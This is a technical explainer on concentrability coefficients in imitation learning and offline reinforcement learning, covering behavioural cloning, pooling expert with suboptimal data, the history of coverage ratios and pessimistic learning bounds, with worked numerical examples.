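# Concentrability coefficients in imitation learning from mixed expert and suboptimal data

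## Imitating an expert from a few good demonstrations and many ordinary ones

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of a competent demonstrator. The recordings pair each situation with the action the demonstrator took, and the system looks for a rule that would choose the same actions. Engineers use imitation where showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a numerical score for it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of grasping objects with a robot, and treats training language models on human text as another case of the same problem.

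Good demonstrations are hard to collect. In robotics, they require skilled operators and well-tuned controllers (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026, *Ambient Diffusion Policy*), and every collection effort also produces failures and clumsy runs. A learner therefore often has a little expert data and a lot of offline data, recorded beforehand from policies that may be much worse. Most guarantees about the offline data involve the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the expert visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the offline data.

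In *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick up a table leg and insert it into a hole in the table. They had 50 expert runs, all from a narrow range of starting positions, and 150 runs from a much wider range in which the arm picked up the leg but failed to insert it. A policy that copied only the expert runs succeeded in 25% of 40 attempts. A policy that copied all 200 runs never succeeded. Their method, which used the failed runs to learn how to get back to situations the expert had handled, succeeded half the time.

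In a simulated task from the same work, the learner had to place a square nut over a peg, using 20 expert runs and 80 from a novice. The three success rates were 8%, 34% and 56%, so plain copying of all the runs did help here. This is probably because the novice attempted the whole task, whereas none of the 150 poor runs with the table leg contains a successful insertion.

### States, occupancies and the imitation gap

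Theorists describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has a set of states S (for the arm, roughly the camera images and the gripper's position), a set of actions A (small movements of the gripper) and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. Each episode begins in a random state. At step h the learner takes an action a in state s, earns a reward r_h(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

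A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return V(π) is its expected total reward in an episode. In imitation learning, the learner never sees the rewards, which are used only to evaluate the learned policy. The evaluation measures the imitation gap, which is the expert's return minus the learned policy's. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the gap is at most H, the number of steps in an episode.

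One more quantity recurs throughout the theory. Let d_h^π(s,a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The average of these probabilities over the H steps is the policy's occupancy, d^π. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, write the return in terms of the stepwise probabilities:

V(π) = Σ_h Σ_(s,a) d_h^π(s,a) · r_h(s,a)

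If the rewards stay the same from step to step, a policy's expected return is H times the average reward under its occupancy. So a policy that visits the same state-action pairs as the expert, at the same steps and equally often, earns the expert's expected return whatever the rewards are, which is why an imitator doesn't need to know them.

### Behavioural cloning and covariate shift

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate an expert, is supervised learning with recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. When the states are few enough to list in a table, the solution can be found by counting. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives this solution as a policy in which each action is taken as often as the expert took it in that state at that step, or at random if the state is not in the data.

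Supervised learning assumes that a model will receive the same mix of inputs in use as in training, but a cloned policy's actions affect which inputs it receives next. The resulting mismatch is called covariate shift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes it as a feedback loop: a small error leads to states that the expert rarely visited, where the policy is more likely to make further errors that take it further away still. A robot arm that grips a table leg slightly off-centre may end up with a view that appears in no expert run.

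*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short calculation of the reward lost to errors. Suppose that a policy errs with probability ε at each step and earns nothing more after its first error. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the policy then loses the H−t+1 rewards that remain. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most H²ε, and never more than H. With 100 steps and an error probability of one in a thousand, the expected loss is about 4.9 rewards, compared with 0.1 if each error lost only the reward for its own step. Doubling the episode to 200 steps nearly quadruples the expected loss, to 18.8.

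The error rate itself depends on how much of the expert's territory the recordings cover. Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and N recorded trajectories. At a given step, a state that the expert visits with probability p is missing from all N of them with probability (1−p)^N. It therefore adds p(1−p)^N to the chance of meeting an unseen state. That product is below 1/N for every p, so the sum over all states is at most |S|/N, where |S| is the number of states. Putting this in place of ε gives the standard guarantee for a learner that has expert data alone:

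imitation gap ≲ min{H, |S|H²/N}

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Here N is the number of whole trajectories, each H state-action pairs long, though in other results it is the number of individual pairs. Li and colleagues restate the bound and use it as the baseline for judging any use of supplementary data.

Without other data, this baseline requires many expert trajectories. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, and ignoring the constant, the bound is vacuous until N passes 100,000, and bringing the gap down to 10 takes a million trajectories. Rajaraman and colleagues construct tasks on which every learner, not only cloning, has a gap of this order, even if it can query the expert during its own practice runs.

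### When a longer task is really harder

The H² in this bound owes a good deal to the setting in which Rajaraman and colleagues worked. Foster and colleagues changed two things. They let the total reward of an episode lie between 0 and some number R, and they let the learner choose from any finite class Π of candidate policies that contains the expert (the theory's word for this is "realizable"). Their learner picks the candidate under which the recorded actions are most probable. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1−δ,

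imitation gap ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N

and H does not appear. The argument compares whole episodes instead of single steps. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they have no way of ending up in different places except by chance events that affect both alike. So the probability of a disagreement somewhere in the episode is the same whether one follows the expert and checks the learner or the other way round. Errors measured on the expert's states carry over to the learner's own states for free, and an episode with a disagreement loses at most R.

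The gap can still depend on the horizon H through R and the size of Π. A task that gives a single reward, for success, has R = 1. If policies use the same parameters at every step, as practically all neural-network policies do, log|Π| need not grow with H. When R = 1 and log|Π| does not grow, longer episodes do not widen the gap. If the task gives a reward at every step, R equals H and the gap grows linearly with H. If policies also use a separate rule for each step, log|Π| is multiplied by H too, and the gap grows as H², which matches the tabular bound. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with returns rescaled to be comparable, Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not widen the gap.

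This result is weaker if the expert acts partly at random. The gap then shrinks only as 1/√N in the worst case, and with rewards at every step a fixed accuracy again takes on the order of H² trajectories. Mistakes in the recordings are a bigger problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step, where the goal is to match the expert without the noise. A learner that has only recordings needs a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with H once η exceeds roughly 1/H, even if it knows the noise distribution exactly. For example, at a 10% error rate, only about one 50-step episode in 190 has no errors. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues covers only matching whoever produced the data, and a large log of ordinary runs comes from demonstrators the learner should not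 match.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, like the movements of a gripper, simple cloned policies can make errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even in well-behaved control systems. Expert data that are sufficiently spread out prevent this. The tabular bound therefore helps explain how errors arise, but it does not limit how large they can get for robots. The expert runs with the table leg all come from a narrow range of starts, so they are probably closer to the case where errors grow exponentially.

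### What a record of ordinary behaviour contains

Wei and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the useful part of poor data from the harmful part. A simulated robot had to sort red blocks into the left bin and blue blocks into the right. The data contained 50 demonstrations of this task and 200 of the opposite sorting. Training on the 50 correct demonstrations alone gave a success rate of 61.0%, while training on both sets, with the best weighting they found, gave 22.7%. The extra demonstrations taught the robot to grasp, but also to sort the wrong way. The share of blocks it placed in any bin rose from 61.9% to 87.2%, while the share of placed blocks that went into the correct bin fell from 98.6% to 26.0%.

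The policy generates a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. As a remedy, Wei and colleagues used the wrongly sorted runs to train only the low-noise stages, which determine fine motion, and success rose to 93.3%.

The usefulness of the 200 runs therefore depends on what the learner takes from them. A full record of one step contains a state, an action, the next state and, if someone has scored it, a reward. Four ways of using offline data differ in which of these they need.

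When the data include rewards, the learner can use offline reinforcement learning. A run that drops a red block into the right-hand bin has a low score, and the learner can look for actions that score better, possibly joining pieces of several mediocre runs into one good one. This method's guarantees, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises them, come from pessimism (penalising a policy for relying on poorly covered state-action pairs) and hold when the data cover the policy the learner is aiming for. Rewards are often missing in practice. Huang and colleagues note that specifying them can take considerable knowledge of the task, and they instead give every expert step a reward of 1 and every other step 0.

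Without rewards, the learner can still treat the recorded actions as labels and copy them. The quality of the behaviour policy, which produced the offline data, then matters directly, because wrong actions in states that the expert also visits give the learner conflicting labels. Lower-quality data does not always hurt. In a maze task of Wei and colleagues, training on 50 smooth paths gave a success rate of 57.5%. Adding 5,000 jittery paths, which carried about 98% of the weight in training, raised it to 99.4% but made the motion about twice as rough. Current practice in robotics also copies actions from mixed data, while trying to tell good labels from bad. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, train a general-purpose robot model on failed episodes and on runs by its predecessors. They warn that naive training on such a mixture averages good and bad behaviour, so they mark each episode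 with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and then request top quality when the robot runs.

The same log also provides evidence about the dynamics, meaning which state follows each action. A block falls into a bin in the same way whether or not it belongs there, so even a bad decision can provide accurate data about transitions. A learner that knows the transitions can work out where its own errors would lead and steer back. For a deterministic expert and fully known transitions, Rajaraman and colleagues lower the bound to min{H√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N}. In the example with 1,000 states, 100 steps and a million trajectories, the bound on the gap falls from 10 to 1. With real offline data, a learner can only estimate the transitions, and only where the behaviour policy went. Even so, *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*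 (2021) reports successful imitation on simulated control tasks where behavioural cloning failed completely, using very few expert pairs and data from behaviour policies that earned less than half the expert's return.

Finally, a learner can use only the states in the log, as starting points for practice. The learner has to try its own actions from these states, so this method requires a simulator or a real system that someone can set up in a chosen configuration. The recorded actions can be of any quality. For example, a run that ends with a red block in the wrong bin still includes a moment when the gripper holds the block above the table. The learner can practise placing the block from there without first mastering the grasp.

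## The concentrability coefficient and what pooling data does to it

Whichever way a learner uses the log, it can learn little about situations that the log does not contain. The concentrability coefficient measures how serious that problem is. Write d^E for the expert's occupancy and d^B for the behaviour policy's, so that d^B(s,a) is the probability that a random entry in the offline data is the pair (s,a). Then

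C_B = max over (s,a) of d^E(s,a) / d^B(s,a)

where the maximum runs over the pairs that the expert visits. If the data never contain one of these pairs, C_B is infinite. It is never below 1, because both occupancies add up to 1 and the expert's cannot be the smaller of the two everywhere. It equals 1 only if the two occupancies are identical.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) note in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that with a single state and a single decision, the coefficient is 1 divided by the share of the data that contains the right action. If that action makes up a tenth of the data, the coefficient is 10. If every possible state-action pair appears in the data with probability at least q, the coefficient is at most 1/q for any expert.

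### From errors on the data to errors on the expert's path

A learner can check its errors on the offline data, but the imitation gap depends on its errors where the expert goes. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove an identity that makes this precise. They work with discounted rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, γ is a number just below 1, and 1/(1−γ) takes the place of the horizon. The first policy's return minus the second's equals 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage over the state-action pairs that the first policy visits. The advantage of an action is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the second policy than to follow the second policy from the start. If the expert is the first policy and the learner is the second, the average is over the pairs that the expert visits.

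The change of measure turns an average over the data into a bound on an average over the expert's pairs. Let f(s,a) be any error function that is never negative, such as the probability that a model is wrong about a pair. The short derivation multiplies and divides by d^B:

Σ d^E(s,a) f(s,a) = Σ d^B(s,a) · [d^E(s,a)/d^B(s,a)] · f(s,a) ≤ C_B · Σ d^B(s,a) f(s,a)

The inequality holds because f is never negative, so replacing each ratio in square brackets with the largest one cannot make any term smaller. If a model is wrong on 1% of the offline data and C_B is 4, it is wrong on at most 4% of the expert's pairs. If C_B is 200, the bound is 200%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

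No constant smaller than C_B works for every f, because the two sides are equal when f is 1 at the pair with the largest ratio and 0 everywhere else. A guarantee that assumes nothing about where the errors fall must therefore use C_B. If the errors fall on well-covered pairs, the actual factor is smaller.

### Why one rare pair can decide the coefficient

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the last one is a push that seats a table leg in its hole. The demonstrators who produced the log match the expert for the first 99 steps but get the push right in only one run in 50. The ratio is 1 at the first 99 pairs and 50 at the last, so C_B is 50.

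A model that always gets the push wrong, but gets everything else the expert does right, can have an average error of only 0.02% on this log, because the correct push is one entry in 5,000. On the expert's path its average error is 1%, 50 times as much. If the task only rewards a seated leg, that 1% is enough to make every episode fail. Averaging the ratio over the expert's steps would give about 1.5 and would largely hide the problem. Such averages do give tighter bounds in other cases, which is why *Q⋆ Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a weighted square of the ratio.

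It also matters whether the ratio compares states or state-action pairs. A policy's occupancy of a pair is its occupancy of the state times the probability of the action there, so the ratio splits into two factors:

d^E(s,a)/d^B(s,a) = [d^E(s)/d^B(s)] · [π_E(a|s)/π_B(a|s)]

In every state, the second factor is at least 1 for some action the expert takes, so the coefficient over pairs is never smaller than the one over states, and it can be far larger. For example, the wrongly sorted runs of Wei and colleagues can cover the expert's states well until the gripper holds a block, but never include the expert's next movement.

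The data must cover state-action pairs if the learner copies actions or estimates where the expert's actions lead. Coverage of states is enough if the learner uses the data only for starting states, which is why Kakade and Langford's ratio is defined over states.

### Pooling expert and offline data

Now put the N expert pairs and the M offline pairs together. The expert share is α = N/(N+M), and a random entry in the pool has the distribution

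d^mix = α·d^E + (1−α)·d^B

The pooled coefficient C_mix is the largest ratio of d^E to d^mix. For the short derivation, divide the top and bottom of that ratio by d^E:

d^E/d^mix = 1 / (α + (1−α)·d^B/d^E)

This is largest where d^B/d^E is smallest, which is the pair where d^E/d^B reaches its maximum C_B. Therefore

C_mix = 1 / (α + (1−α)/C_B)

If C_B is infinite, the second term vanishes and C_mix is 1/α. Pooling therefore always gives a finite coefficient, but the expert data alone guarantee this. If a tenth of the pool is expert data, the coefficient is at most 10 whatever the rest of the pool contains.

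Counting appearances shows what the offline data really add. In expectation, the pool contains the pair (s,a) N·d^E(s,a) + M·d^B(s,a) times. By the definition of C_B, d^B(s,a) is at least d^E(s,a)/C_B. So, in a second line of short derivation,

expected count ≥ (N + M/C_B) · d^E(s,a)

The right-hand side is the expected count from N + M/C_B expert samples, so C_B offline pairs add at least as much to the expected count as one expert pair. This holds even if the pairs come from whole episodes and depend on one another, because expected counts add regardless of dependence. N + M/C_B also equals the size of the pool divided by C_mix.

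As a running example, take N = 100 expert pairs and M = 900 offline pairs. The behaviour policy visits every state as often as the expert does but picks the expert's action only a quarter of the time. The state factor is 1 and the action factor is 1/0.25, so C_B = 4. With α = 0.1, C_mix is 1/(0.1 + 0.9/4), or about 3.08. The pool is worth 100 + 900/4 = 325 expert samples. The same 900 pairs are worth much less if they come from a policy that covers the expert poorly:

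| C_B | C_mix | Equivalent expert samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 325 |
| 20 | 6.90 | 145 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 109 |
| infinite | 10.00 | 100 |

The exchange rate depends only on how often the right pairs appear, regardless of what else is in the data. In the running example, the 325 entries with the expert's action come with 675 in which the behaviour policy took a different action, so a learner that imitates all the entries indiscriminately would copy the wrong action about two times in three.

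### Growth with the horizon

The running example assumes that the behaviour policy keeps visiting the expert's states however often it picks another action. In many tasks, though, a wrong action leads to states the expert doesn't visit. In the extreme case, the behaviour policy never returns to the expert's path once it has left. If it agrees with the expert with probability p at each step, it is still on the path after h steps with probability p^h, while a deterministic expert in a deterministic task is always on it. The ratio at the last step is then 1/p^H.

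With p = 0.25 and 10 steps, C_B is 4^10, or about 1.05 million. The 900 offline pairs make up 90 episodes, and the chance that any of them follows the expert to the end is less than one in 11,000. With a better behaviour policy that agrees with the expert 90% of the time, C_B is only about 194, even over 50 steps.

The ratio differs greatly between steps, which the single number does not show. At the first step of the 10-step task it is only 4, so the pool is equivalent to 325 expert samples there. The pool is equivalent to 156 at the second step, 114 at the third, and hardly more than the 100 expert samples alone from the fifth on. A log like this therefore adds a lot of information about the start of the task but almost none about the end.

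C_B may stop growing with episode length if the behaviour policy can return to the expert's path. Suppose again that the policy agrees with the expert 90% of the time, but that at each step off the path it has a 10% chance of returning. It then spends at least half its time on the path however long the episode lasts, so C_B is at most 1/(0.5 × 0.9), or about 2.2.

A log can miss the states near a goal even when every wrong step can be reversed. Kakade and Langford describe a row of n states with the goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions move left and one moves right. A step right undoes a step left, but a policy that picks actions at random takes 3(2^n − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal from the far end, or more than 10^15 for n = 50. A log of ordinary length from this policy would almost certainly not contain the states near the goal.

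### Where the definition came from

The coefficient is older than its use with imitation data. Kakade and Langford needed it for conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that practises from starting states drawn from a distribution μ of the user's choice. In each round it looks for better actions in the states it reaches and mixes them into the current policy a little at a time. It stops when the average improvement still on offer is below about ε. The return of the final policy then falls short of the optimum by at most a small multiple of

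ε/(1−γ)² · max over s of d^π*(s)/μ(s)

where π* is an optimal policy. Their limit on the number of rounds does not depend on μ, but the quality of the result does. They suggest choosing μ from prior knowledge of the states that an optimal policy tends to visit.

Munos arrived at a similar ratio while studying approximate dynamic programming, which estimates the long-run value of each state in rounds. Older guarantees depended on the largest error at any state, but most regression methods minimise an average error. *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (Munos, 2003) therefore gave bounds in terms of a weighted average of squared errors. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) extended the approach to value iteration, which computes each new estimate from the previous estimates of the states that follow. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*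 (Munos and Szepesvári) later accounted for the error from using a finite random sample.

An error made in one round of value iteration spreads to the next through whichever policy looks best in that round. Nobody knows these policies in advance, so Munos took the maximum over all possible policies. Dividing the probability of being in a state after m steps by that state's share of the data gives a ratio, and the coefficient c(m) is the largest value of this ratio over all states and all sequences of m policies. The final coefficient is a discounted average of c(m) over m.

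The result depends heavily on the task. Suppose that starting states and data are both spread evenly over n states. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, Munos's coefficient is 1. If some policy sends every state to the same one, the coefficient is n, and the new bound is no better than the older guarantee. The coefficient can also be 1 in a task without any randomness, if every policy shuffles the states so that no two lead to the same successor.

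Scherrer (2013), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, pointed out that Kakade and Langford's ratio had come first and was better, since it involves only one policy. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, then put the main definitions in order. All of them are ratios over states, and the table runs from the best to the worst:

| Coefficient | What it compares with the data | Which policies |
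|---|---|---|
| C_π* | Discounted occupancy over all steps | One optimal policy |
| C_π*^(1) | Each step separately, then a discounted average of the ratios | One optimal policy |
| C^(1,0) | Each step separately, then a discounted average of the ratios | Every sequence of policies |
| C^(2,1,0) | The same, with more weight on later steps | Every sequence of policies |

*Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines one coefficient as strictly better than another if it is finite whenever the other is, and if in at least one task it is finite while the other is infinite.

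The coefficients in the first two rows differ because they treat time differently. If an optimal policy moves along an infinite chain of states, one per step, and the data match its discounted occupancy exactly, then C_π* is 1. But at step i the policy is in state i with certainty, while that state makes up only (1−γ)γ^i of the data. The ratio for that step is 1/((1−γ)γ^i), which cancels the step's weight in the discounted average. Each step therefore adds 1, so the sum is infinite.

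The coefficient increases even more when it must cover all policies instead of one. Suppose the first decision is a choice among 1,000 doors, each leading to a different room. At least one room has no more than a thousandth of the data, and some policy always goes there. An all-policy coefficient is therefore at least on the order of 1,000, whatever the data. A single-policy coefficient depends only on the rooms that policy visits, and it falls to 1 when the data come from that policy. Scherrer (2013) uses a version with infinitely many doors, in which no data distribution makes the all-policy coefficient finite.

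These differences affect which algorithm has the better guarantee. Standard approximate policy iteration switches fully to the new policy in each round, and its guarantees involve only the two all-policy coefficients in the table. Conservative policy iteration has a guarantee with C_π*, but needs many more rounds. Scherrer also analyses a method that keeps every policy it finds and runs them in sequence, which gets close to the better guarantee in few rounds. On about 800 small, randomly generated tasks, the standard method tended to do worst. This fits the theory, although a worse upper bound does not prove that an algorithm performs worse. The differences between the methods almost disappeared as the transitions became more random, which is where all the coefficients are finite.

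Rashidinejad and colleagues brought the single-policy version to offline reinforcement learning. Their coefficient C* is a ratio over state-action pairs, because an offline learner cannot try actions that are missing from the data. Earlier work in that field usually assumed a bound on the ratio for every policy at once. C* places datasets on a single scale from pure expert data, where C* is 1, to broad exploratory data, and guarantees can depend on where a dataset falls on that scale. They define the ratio for any policy the learner is compared with, so replacing the optimal policy with the expert gives C_B. Bounding the ratio for only one policy is a weaker assumption, and it requires a learner that is not misled by pairs the data cover poorly, which is the purpose of pessimism.

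### Why nobody can read the coefficient off the data

Computing C_B exactly requires both occupancies at every pair. In offline reinforcement learning, the target is an optimal policy, which the learner has yet to find. Munos faced this problem when considering how to choose the training distribution, because half of the ideal distribution would come from the optimal policy. Munos suggested using a roughly uniform distribution instead, or the states that a partly random policy reaches. Even if the policy were fully known, the learner could not compute its occupancy exactly, because the occupancy also depends on transition probabilities that the learner has to estimate.

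An imitator is somewhat better off because it has samples from the expert. The obvious estimate divides each pair's frequency in the expert data by its frequency in the offline data, but this still fails badly. Suppose the running example has 500 equally common states. Each expert pair has probability 0.002 under the expert and 0.0005 under the behaviour policy, so the true C_B is 4. A sample of 100 expert pairs contains about 91 different ones. Each has a 64% chance of being absent from the 900 offline pairs, so about 58 are missing and the estimated coefficient is infinite.

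The estimate can also be too low. If the behaviour policy never takes the expert's action in one of the 500 states, the true coefficient is infinite. But there is an 82% chance that the 100 expert pairs do not include that state, in which case the data do not reveal the problem. More data reduce both errors, but the coefficient is a maximum, so it always depends on the worst-covered pair, which has the fewest samples. With continuous states, such as camera images, exact repeats hardly ever occur, so counting does not work and learners have to fit a model of the density ratio.

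The coefficient is therefore mainly a way to state the assumptions behind a guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues look for algorithms that do well at every value of C* without being given that value. Steier (2025), in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating proxies for coverage and not deploying a learned policy where these indicate poor coverage. Steier also notes that if C* is infinite, no method can reliably improve a policy without further assumptions.

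Knowing how the data was generated can sometimes give a bound on C_B without measuring it. Suppose an engineer produced the log by running a deterministic expert and replacing its action with a random one with probability at most 10% in every state. The behaviour policy then reproduces the first h steps of any expert episode with at least 0.9^h times the expert's probability. C_B is therefore at most 1/0.9^H in any task, or about 194 for 50 steps, and it reaches that value only where deviations are never undone. This kind of bound isn't available for a log of human operators on an ordinary day.

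## Offline reinforcement learning with rewards: covering one good policy

When the data include a reward for every step, the learner can aim for an optimal policy instead of the expert's, so the relevant ratio is the single-policy coefficient C*. Most early guarantees still required data that cover every policy, even very bad ones, because a learner that picks the actions with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions with little data.

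### Why rarely tried actions look attractive

A multi-armed bandit is a task with one state and one decision, where each action, or "arm", pays a random reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider a good arm that always pays 1/2 and bad arms that pay 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose a log has 1,000 plays, each of which is the good arm with probability 95% and each of 50 bad arms with probability 0.1%. C* is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is close to the best possible value of 1. But if a bad arm is played only once and happens to pay, its average reward in the log is 1. There is a more than 99% chance that at least one of the 50 bad arms has an average above 1/2. A learner that picks the arm with the highest average therefore almost always picks a bad one, and earns 1/4 less per play on average than it would with the good arm.

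A larger dataset does not rule out this failure. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every dataset size of 500 or more, there is a bandit with C* of at most 1.1 on which this rule loses almost 0.3 on average.

The same mistake can occur in every state of a longer task. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a bound that shows which errors matter. Let f(s,a) be the learner's estimate of the long-run value of a pair, and suppose that the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. A consistent estimate would equal the reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. The gap, meaning the optimal policy's return minus the learned policy's, is at most 1/(1−γ) times the sum of two averages:

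- how far f falls below the consistent value, on the pairs that the optimal policy visits
- how far f rises above it, on the pairs that the learned policy visits.

Underestimates do harm only on the optimal policy's path, which any useful dataset has to cover anyway, but overestimates do harm wherever the learned policy goes. The learner chose that policy because its estimates there were high. These guarantees therefore assume that the data cover every policy, for the same reason Munos's do. This assumption can be far more demanding in long tasks than in the earlier example of 1,000 doors. If each of 20 steps is a choice between two doors and no two routes meet, the all-policy ratio at the last step is at least 2^20, or about a million, for any dataset.

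### Subtracting a penalty for thin data

Pessimism removes the need to cover every policy. For a bandit with K arms, the lower-confidence-bound method of Rashidinejad and colleagues works as follows:

1. For each arm a, count its plays N(a) and compute its average reward r̂(a).
2. Subtract a penalty b(a) = √(log(2K/δ) / (2N(a))), where δ is a small failure probability that the user accepts. With probability at least 1−δ, every arm's true mean lies within b(a) of its average.
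3. Choose the arm with the highest r̂(a) − b(a).

In the example above, with δ = 1/1,000, an arm with a single play has a penalty of about 2.4. Even if that play gave a reward of 1, the arm's lower bound is −1.4. The good arm, with about 950 plays, has a penalty of 0.08 and a lower bound of 0.42. A bad arm would need at least 18 plays to beat the good arm, even if every play happened to give a reward of 1.

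A short derivation shows why only the best arm's coverage matters. Let a* be the best arm, â the arm the learner chooses and r the true means, and suppose that every true mean does lie within its penalty. Then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*)

The middle step holds because the learner picked the arm with the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most 2b(a*), which depends only on how many times the best arm was played. The best arm was played at least about N/C* times, where N is now the size of the whole dataset, so the loss is at most on the order of √(C*/N). For a learner that picks the arm with the highest average, the same reasoning gives a bound of b(a*) + b(â), which can be large because the log may contain almost no plays of â.

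The derivation does not require a* to be the best arm. It holds for any arm, so a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as the best arm that the data cover well. Jiang and Xie extend this to policies in longer tasks, where the guarantee is still useful if the data cover a good policy but not an optimal one.

For a Markov decision process, Rashidinejad and colleagues build the penalty into value iteration. The learner estimates the average reward r̂ and the next-state frequencies P̂ for each pair, and then repeats the update

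Q(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − b(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) · V(s′), with V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

The penalty again shrinks with the square root of the count, but is multiplied by 1/(1−γ), the largest possible return. Because the update passes values backwards, a penalty for sparse data at a plan's tenth step also lowers the plan's estimated value at its first step. The algorithm also keeps a state's old value whenever the new one is lower. With high probability, its estimates never exceed the true value of its current policy, and the gap is at most about twice the sum of the discounted penalties along the optimal policy's path.

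That sum gives the rate. Write S for the number of states and d*(s) for how often the optimal policy visits state s. By the definition of C*, the data contain the optimal action in that state about N·d*(s)/C* times or more. Leaving out the horizon and logarithms, the average penalty on the optimal path is at most

Σ_s d*(s) · √(C*/(N·d*(s))) = √(C*/N) · Σ_s √d*(s) ≤ √(S·C*/N)

The sum has one term per state, because a deterministic optimal policy takes only one action in each. The number of actions therefore enters only through logarithms.

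### From 1/N to 1/√N

A contextual bandit has many states but still only one decision per episode, like choosing which article to show a visitor. For at least two states, Rashidinejad and colleagues sharpen the bound to

gap ≲ √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N

They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 states and 10,000 samples the bound is 0.01 at C* = 1, 0.11 at C* = 2 and 0.21 at C* = 5. Ten times as much data lowers these to 0.001, 0.033 and 0.064. The bound therefore shrinks by a factor of ten for pure expert data (C* = 1), but only by a factor of about three for the other two datasets.

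The S/N term comes from states where the optimal action never appears in the data. At C* = 1 it is the only term left, and it matches the rate of behavioural cloning, even though the algorithm has no information about who produced the data.

The square-root term comes from comparing noisy rewards. It contains C*−1 instead of C* because the comparison matters only in some states. Where the optimal action is at least ten times as common in the data as all the others together, the penalties on the others are so large that the learner almost always chooses correctly, whatever the rewards. The optimal policy cannot spend much of its time in the remaining states. Optimal actions make up at least 1/C* of the data, so wrong ones make up at most 1 − 1/C*. In each remaining state, the optimal policy's share of time is at most C* times the optimal action's share of the data, so it is less than 10C*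 times the wrong actions' share. Summing over these states gives at most 10C*(1 − 1/C*) = 10(C*−1).

For larger C*, *Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses a construction to show why no method can avoid the square root. In each state, the behaviour policy picks evenly among C* actions, one of which is slightly better than the rest. The log narrows the choice to these actions, but their frequencies don't show which is best. Each action has about N/(S·C*) samples, too few to detect a difference in reward much smaller than √(S·C*/N).

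Bandits with a single state are an exception. If C* is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half the data in expectation, so a learner can ignore the rewards and pick the most-played arm. This fails only if the best arm happens not to be the most played in the dataset. With C* = 1.5 and 1,000 plays, the expected loss is below 10^−25, while the pessimistic method's bound is about 0.04. Above C* = 2, a bad arm can be the most common, and the rule can fail completely.

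No single penalty setting gives the pessimistic method the best rate both for C* < 2 and for C* > 2. The method becomes the most-played rule when the penalty is very heavy and the highest-average rule when it is very light. Matching the exponential rate for C* < 2 requires a penalty that grows so fast with N that the method loses its √(C*/N) rate at C* = 6.

With more than one state, choosing the most common action can fail even when C* is below 2. At C* = 1.2, for example, the wrong actions can all fall in a fifth of the states and outnumber the right ones there. The loss then stays at about 0.2 however much data the learner has.

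For Markov decision processes, the upper and lower bounds of Rashidinejad and colleagues do not quite meet:

| Setting | Pessimistic method's gap at most | Limit for every method |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* below 2 | √(C*/N) | Exponentially small in N |
| Bandit, C* of 2 or more | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| Contextual bandit | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N |
| Markov decision process, C* up to about 1 + 1/N | S/((1−γ)⁴N) | S/((1−γ)²N) |
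| Markov decision process, larger C* | √(S·C*/((1−γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |

### Data that are almost all expert

In the last row, the upper and lower bounds have different powers of the horizon 1/(1−γ), and the upper bound has C* where the lower bound has C*−1. The second difference hardly matters when C* is 2 or 5, but it does when C* is close to 1. With 100 states, a million samples and C* = 1.01, the upper bound is 0.010 and the lower bound is 0.0011, ignoring the horizon factors.

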